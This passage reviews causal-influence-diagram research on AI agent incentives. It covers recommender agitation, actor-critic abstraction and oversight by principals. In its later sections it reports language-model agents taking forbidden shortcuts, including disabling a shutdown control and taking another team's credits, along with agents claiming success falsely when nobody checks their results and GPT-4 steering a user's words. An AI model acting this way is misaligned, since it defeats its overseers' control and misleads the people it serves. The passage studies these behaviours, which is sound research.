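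Goyal and Yadav prove that the agent must have a model that predicts its observations. This model need not cover everything in the environment. If a recommender never receives any sign of users' moods, a model that predicts all its observations perfectly may contain nothing about whether users are agitated, and the designer has to measure agitation some other way.

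## How the way the graph is drawn changes the answer

The result of an incentive test depends on the graph, and a modeller can often draw several graphs of the same system. Two graphs can both fit every record of the system's behaviour, even though an outcome is a means in one and a side effect in the other.

### Same records, different arrows

Carey gives a minimal example. An action D is 0 or 1, and another variable, W, always copies it. One graph has an arrow from W to utility because the utility is W + D, while the other has no such arrow because the utility is 2·D. The two models give D, W and the utility the same values whatever policy the agent follows.

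Suppose that heated posts agitate every user and get two clicks, while plain posts agitate nobody and get none. The heated post itself might cause one click and agitation the other, or the post might cause both. If heated posts left users as calm as plain posts do, they would get one click in the first case and two in the second. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on agitation only if agitation causes clicks. Comparing users who saw different posts can't show whether it does. Someone would have to calm users while they look at heated posts and see whether they click less.

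Reversing an arrow can also change the answer. Suppose every sport fan belongs to a sports club and nobody else does, and the recommender matches its posts to users' tastes. If joining a club makes people like sport, changing a user's membership would change her taste and the post she sees, so membership has a response incentive. If liking sport makes people join, changing her membership would change neither. The site's records look the same in both cases. If the law protected club members from different treatment, the recommender would be counterfactually unfair to them only in the first case.

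Both graphs in each pair satisfy earlier definitions of a causal influence diagram, which require only that everything the decision affects be downstream of it. The incentive tests rely on the stronger assumption that every arrow is causal.

### A Q-learner drawn two ways

In these examples, one of the two graphs is wrong. Carey analyses a harder case, suggested by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, where both graphs describe the system accurately.

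Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method in which the system estimates how much reward each action will bring in each state, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In Carey's version, the system acts once, and its action affects the next state, which determines the reward. A natural diagram shows the whole system as one agent with the reward as its utility. In this diagram, the next state lies on a path from the action to the utility, so it can be a means to higher reward.

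But a modeller could also treat only the part that selects the action as the agent. Its utility is the estimate, which depends on the current state and the action. The action still changes the next state, but no path leads from the next state to the estimate, so the next state is a side effect. It can have an impact incentive but no instrumental control incentive.

The original recommender could work this way, with stored estimates of 4.5 clicks for plain posts and 6 for heated ones. If heated posts had the same effect on users' moods as plain posts, they would get only 3.5 clicks, but the stored estimate would still be 6. Agitation is therefore a means if utility is the number of clicks and a side effect if utility is the estimate. The recommender shows heated posts either way, because the estimate of 6 includes the clicks that agitation brought during training. As Carey warns, a system's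 influence on a supposed side effect may still be finely tuned to its objective.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) makes the general point that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as its proxy. For a recommender that maximises predicted clicks, it suggests learning the predictions from users who have each seen only one post. The predictions then can't include clicks that earlier posts gained by changing users' opinions. This method would not help with the original recommender, because a single heated post agitates users before they click.

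A mechanised graph does show the problem. The rule that produces the estimates depends on how posts affect moods, so the graph with the estimate as utility violates the condition that Kenton and colleagues set for trusting the ordinary tests. Carey points out that someone still has to choose which variables count as mechanisms when drawing the graph.

### Merging an actor and a critic

Christiano raised a similar objection using actor-critic systems, which have two learning components. The critic estimates the reward for each action, and the actor uses these estimates to choose an action. Kenton and colleagues draw the two components as separate agents. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is minus the squared difference between that estimate and the actual reward.

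The action affects the state of the world and hence the reward, but the graph has no path from the state or the reward to the actor's utility. Both affect the critic's utility, but the critic's estimates have no arrow to either of them. The single-agent test, applied to the actor and the critic separately, therefore finds no instrumental control incentive on the state, even though the system as a whole learns to steer the state towards higher reward. Kenton and colleagues noted that a simpler graph, with one agent that maximises reward, gives the expected answer, but they did not explain what justifies using it.

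*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) supplies the justification. It starts with a detailed model, a simpler one, and a translation of variables and interventions from the first to the second. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the simpler model.

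A model containing only the action, the state and the reward is provably a valid abstraction of the one-step actor-critic system. It leaves out the critic, and the remaining decision-maker behaves as an agent that maximises reward. Suppose heated posts come to agitate only 20 per cent of the recommender's users. The critic lowers its estimate for heated posts from 6 clicks to 4, and the actor switches to plain posts, which get 4.5. A single agent that maximised clicks would make the same switch. In the merged graph, agitation is on the path from posts to clicks, so under the test it can be a means to clicks.

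This works only while the critic keeps its estimates up to date. If engineers froze them at 6 and 4.5, the actor would go on showing heated posts, and the merged model would make the wrong prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out agency in the whole. If none of the merged parts adapts to changes elsewhere, and the translation keeps different observations distinct, the merged decision-maker is not an agent except in a trivial sense. (Anything at all maximises a utility that never varies.)

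A group may be more or less like a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as a single agent. The table compares the errors in these predictions with those of a baseline that predicted no change.

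| How each country decides | Error, countries as agents | Error, no change predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the effect of their votes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The countries behave much like agents under the payment and median rules, but not when a random citizen decides. The citizens are the same under all three rules, so a modeller can't tell from the citizens alone whether to draw a country as one decision-maker. A designer who finds no incentive in any component of a system also needs to test the merged graph if the components together behave as an agent.

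### Dividing a task into decisions

The answer also depends on how many decisions the modeller draws. If the agent sets the two dials of Carey's combination lock in separate decisions, whether it has an incentive on the second dial depends on how it set the first. If one decision sets both dials, the incentive is always present, because every optimal policy sets both correctly and moving the second would shut the lock.

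Carey's four strengths of incentive depend on whether the incentive exists under every policy for the other decisions, every optimal policy, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy of any kind. Each strength implies the weaker ones after it. The incentive in the lock example has every strength except the greatest, because only a suboptimal first setting removes it. Optimal policies are the relevant ones for a fully trained system, but a half-trained system may follow others, so a designer who wants to rule out an incentive throughout training has to rule out even the weakest kind. The ordinary single-decision test is enough for this.

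The answer can also depend on where the model ends. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* develops models that can be split into parts and joined together, and illustrates this with a consumer who lives for two periods. Suppose she has ten units to spend, earns no interest, and gets a utility in each period equal to the square root of what she spends. In a model of the first period alone, her savings have no path to utility, so they are a side effect. She does best to spend all ten units, for a utility of 3.16. In the joined model, her savings are a means to later spending, and she does best to save five units, for a total utility of 4.47.

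A modeller can still study the first period separately by adding a utility for savings, equal to the most she could later gain from them. A one-day model of a recommender misses any clicks that agitated users bring when they return the next day, so it can treat agitation as a side effect even though the recommender gains from it over a week.

### Other agents, including the designer

The single-agent tests treat everyone else as part of the environment. Carey expects that modelling other people as agents would rule out some incentives that these tests allow and add others. If another player is known to choose well, the environment can behave in fewer ways, which may remove an incentive. But if the other player learns the agent's policy and reacts to it, the policy has effects that no arrow in the ordinary graph represents.

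The designer can be such a player. Suppose she inspects a recommender's policy before launch and approves it only if it would show plain posts. Without approval, the recommender gets no clicks. Approval comes before any post, so no arrow runs from posts to approval, and the single-agent test rules out an instrumental control incentive on approval. Yet a policy of showing heated posts gets no clicks, while one of showing plain posts gets 4.5. A training process that takes the inspection into account will select plain posts to get approval.

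Kenton and colleagues leave a general incentive test for several agents to future work, as does Carey. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) takes a different approach, applying economists' models of employers and workers to personal AI agents. In this model, a principal decides how much computing power, memory and authority the agent gets, how thoroughly to check its results, and what bonus to pay. The agent then chooses an effort level that the principal can't see. If nobody checks the results, the agent does best by claiming success every time.

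Suppose the agent gains 1 unit of utility from the bonus and loses 0.2 by making an effort. Effort raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. Without checks, the agent gets the bonus whether or not it succeeds, so effort only lowers its utility by 0.2. If the principal checks every result, effort increases the expected bonus by 0.4 and is worthwhile. But checking reduces the principal's utility and can't improve finished work, so the principal has a reason to skip it. An agent that foresees this will make no effort. Real success is therefore a means to the bonus only if the principal can commit to checking in advance. Anyone who draws a graph of the agent alone has to assume whether the principal can do so.

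Su also ran two language models on 60 tasks with checkable answers, for 240 runs in total. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on the success rate. A system that allocated resources to tasks raised the success rate on the hardest group from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. Extra resources can improve results directly, so this isn't evidence that the models responded to an incentive.

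### What the tests leave open

Even when everyone agrees on the graph, the graphical tests can only rule incentives out, and they don't measure how strong an incentive is. Suppose agitation adds 0.01 clicks instead of 5. Plain posts then get 4.001 clicks and heated posts 3.006, so the recommender shows plain posts. It still has an instrumental control incentive on agitation, because plain posts would get 4.006 clicks if they agitated as many people as heated ones do. The graph hasn't changed, but the incentive is now far too weak to affect what users see.

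The strength of an incentive is hard to measure because the definitions compare two worlds that nobody can observe together. Carey notes that this matters little when the graph alone rules out an incentive, since nobody then has to calculate the difference between those worlds. Estimating that difference from data requires further assumptions about independence, or new definitions that are easier to test.

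There is also little reason to expect the agent to supply the answers. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a sufficiently adaptable agent has information about what interventions would do, but it doesn't imply that the agent has information about what would have happened in a particular case under a different action.

All the tests assume that the modeller knows the causal structure. Everitt and colleagues think this is less of a problem than it sounds, because many of the arrows follow from how the designer builds the agent and its objective. Carey adds that the tests aren't useful to a designer who has enough experimental data to measure properties such as fairness directly.

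Some situations don't suit a fixed graph. Suppose heated posts open a comment section and plain posts don't. Then one comment can influence the next only after a heated post. A decision tree can represent this by giving the two actions different branches, but it takes up more space. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) lists this among the limits of the diagrams, along with two assumptions about the agent. The first is that the agent's beliefs about the world are accurate. Incentives often depend on what the agent believes as much as on how the world is, so a recommender that wrongly thinks agitation drives users away may try to calm them. The second is that the agent considers only what its action causes. The tests would not apply to an agent that treats its choice as evidence about what identical systems elsewhere will choose.

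### Tests on trained systems

The theory describes optimal agents, but real systems learn imperfect habits from training, so experiments are needed to test whether their behaviour fits the graphs. A simple prediction is that a system will take an action more often when doing so helps it reach its goal.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested this with ten language models working as agents in a computer terminal. Each of seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling a control that was about to shut down a machine. The researchers varied whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether it helped, and whether the official procedure could succeed. Each model attempted all eight versions of each task three times, for 1,680 runs across all models.

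Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The table gives the rates for six of the eight versions, each with 210 runs.

| Rules on the shortcut | Does the shortcut help? | Official procedure | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Yes | Works | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, and the task is called critical | Yes | Works | 1.9% |
| Vague | Yes | Works | 6.7% |
| Permitted | Yes | Works | 8.1% |
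| Permitted | No | Works | 0.5% |
| Forbidden | Yes | Blocked | 17.6% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two versions that permit the shortcut. Making the shortcut useless removes the graph's arrow from the shortcut to the task's success. With that change, shortcut use fell from 8.1 to 0.5 per cent. Blocking the official procedure raised shortcut use, because the shortcut was then the only way to finish.

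These changes are in the direction that a graph with task completion as its only utility would predict, but they are smaller. An agent that cared only about completing its task would take the shortcut whenever the official procedure was blocked. The models did so in fewer than one run in five, and completed 12 per cent of the blocked tasks. When a budget task left agents 500 credits short, for example, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. A realistic graph would need at least one more utility node, for following the rules, and its weight would differ between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

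A follow-up with the Gemini models supports this reading. On the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their results don't establish the models' goals, and that the tasks were short, with no live users or lasting consequences.

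Another experiment found behaviour that the graphs don't predict. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language-model agent in grid worlds. When a locked door stood between the agent and its goal, the agent reliably fetched the key first. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, and in another version put a useless key on one of two equally short routes. In both versions the key had no path to utility, but it still systematically influenced what the agent did. An optimal agent could also prefer one of two equally short routes, because it would lose no utility by doing so. But no incentive explains that preference, and a learned association between keys and success is a more likely cause.

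Ward and colleagues also applied their behavioural test of intention to dialogues in which they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that it was a good choice. If the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. By their definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

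Ward and colleagues then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys first and returned to bananas once the user had said "monkey", as one would expect if getting the user to say "monkey" were a means to getting them to say "banana". Each example is a single dialogue and they report no success rates, so the examples show how to apply the definition but not how consistently GPT-4 behaves this way.

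In the banana game, it is also unclear whose objective the graph contains. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that when a model pursues an objective from its prompt, its behaviour doesn't show that it has any objective of its own. According to the paper, no known experiment on deception settles whether it does. A modeller can still treat "the user says banana" as GPT-4's utility and predict the rest of the conversation. But that utility applies only while the instruction does, so a graph that covers many conversations also needs a node for the prompt.
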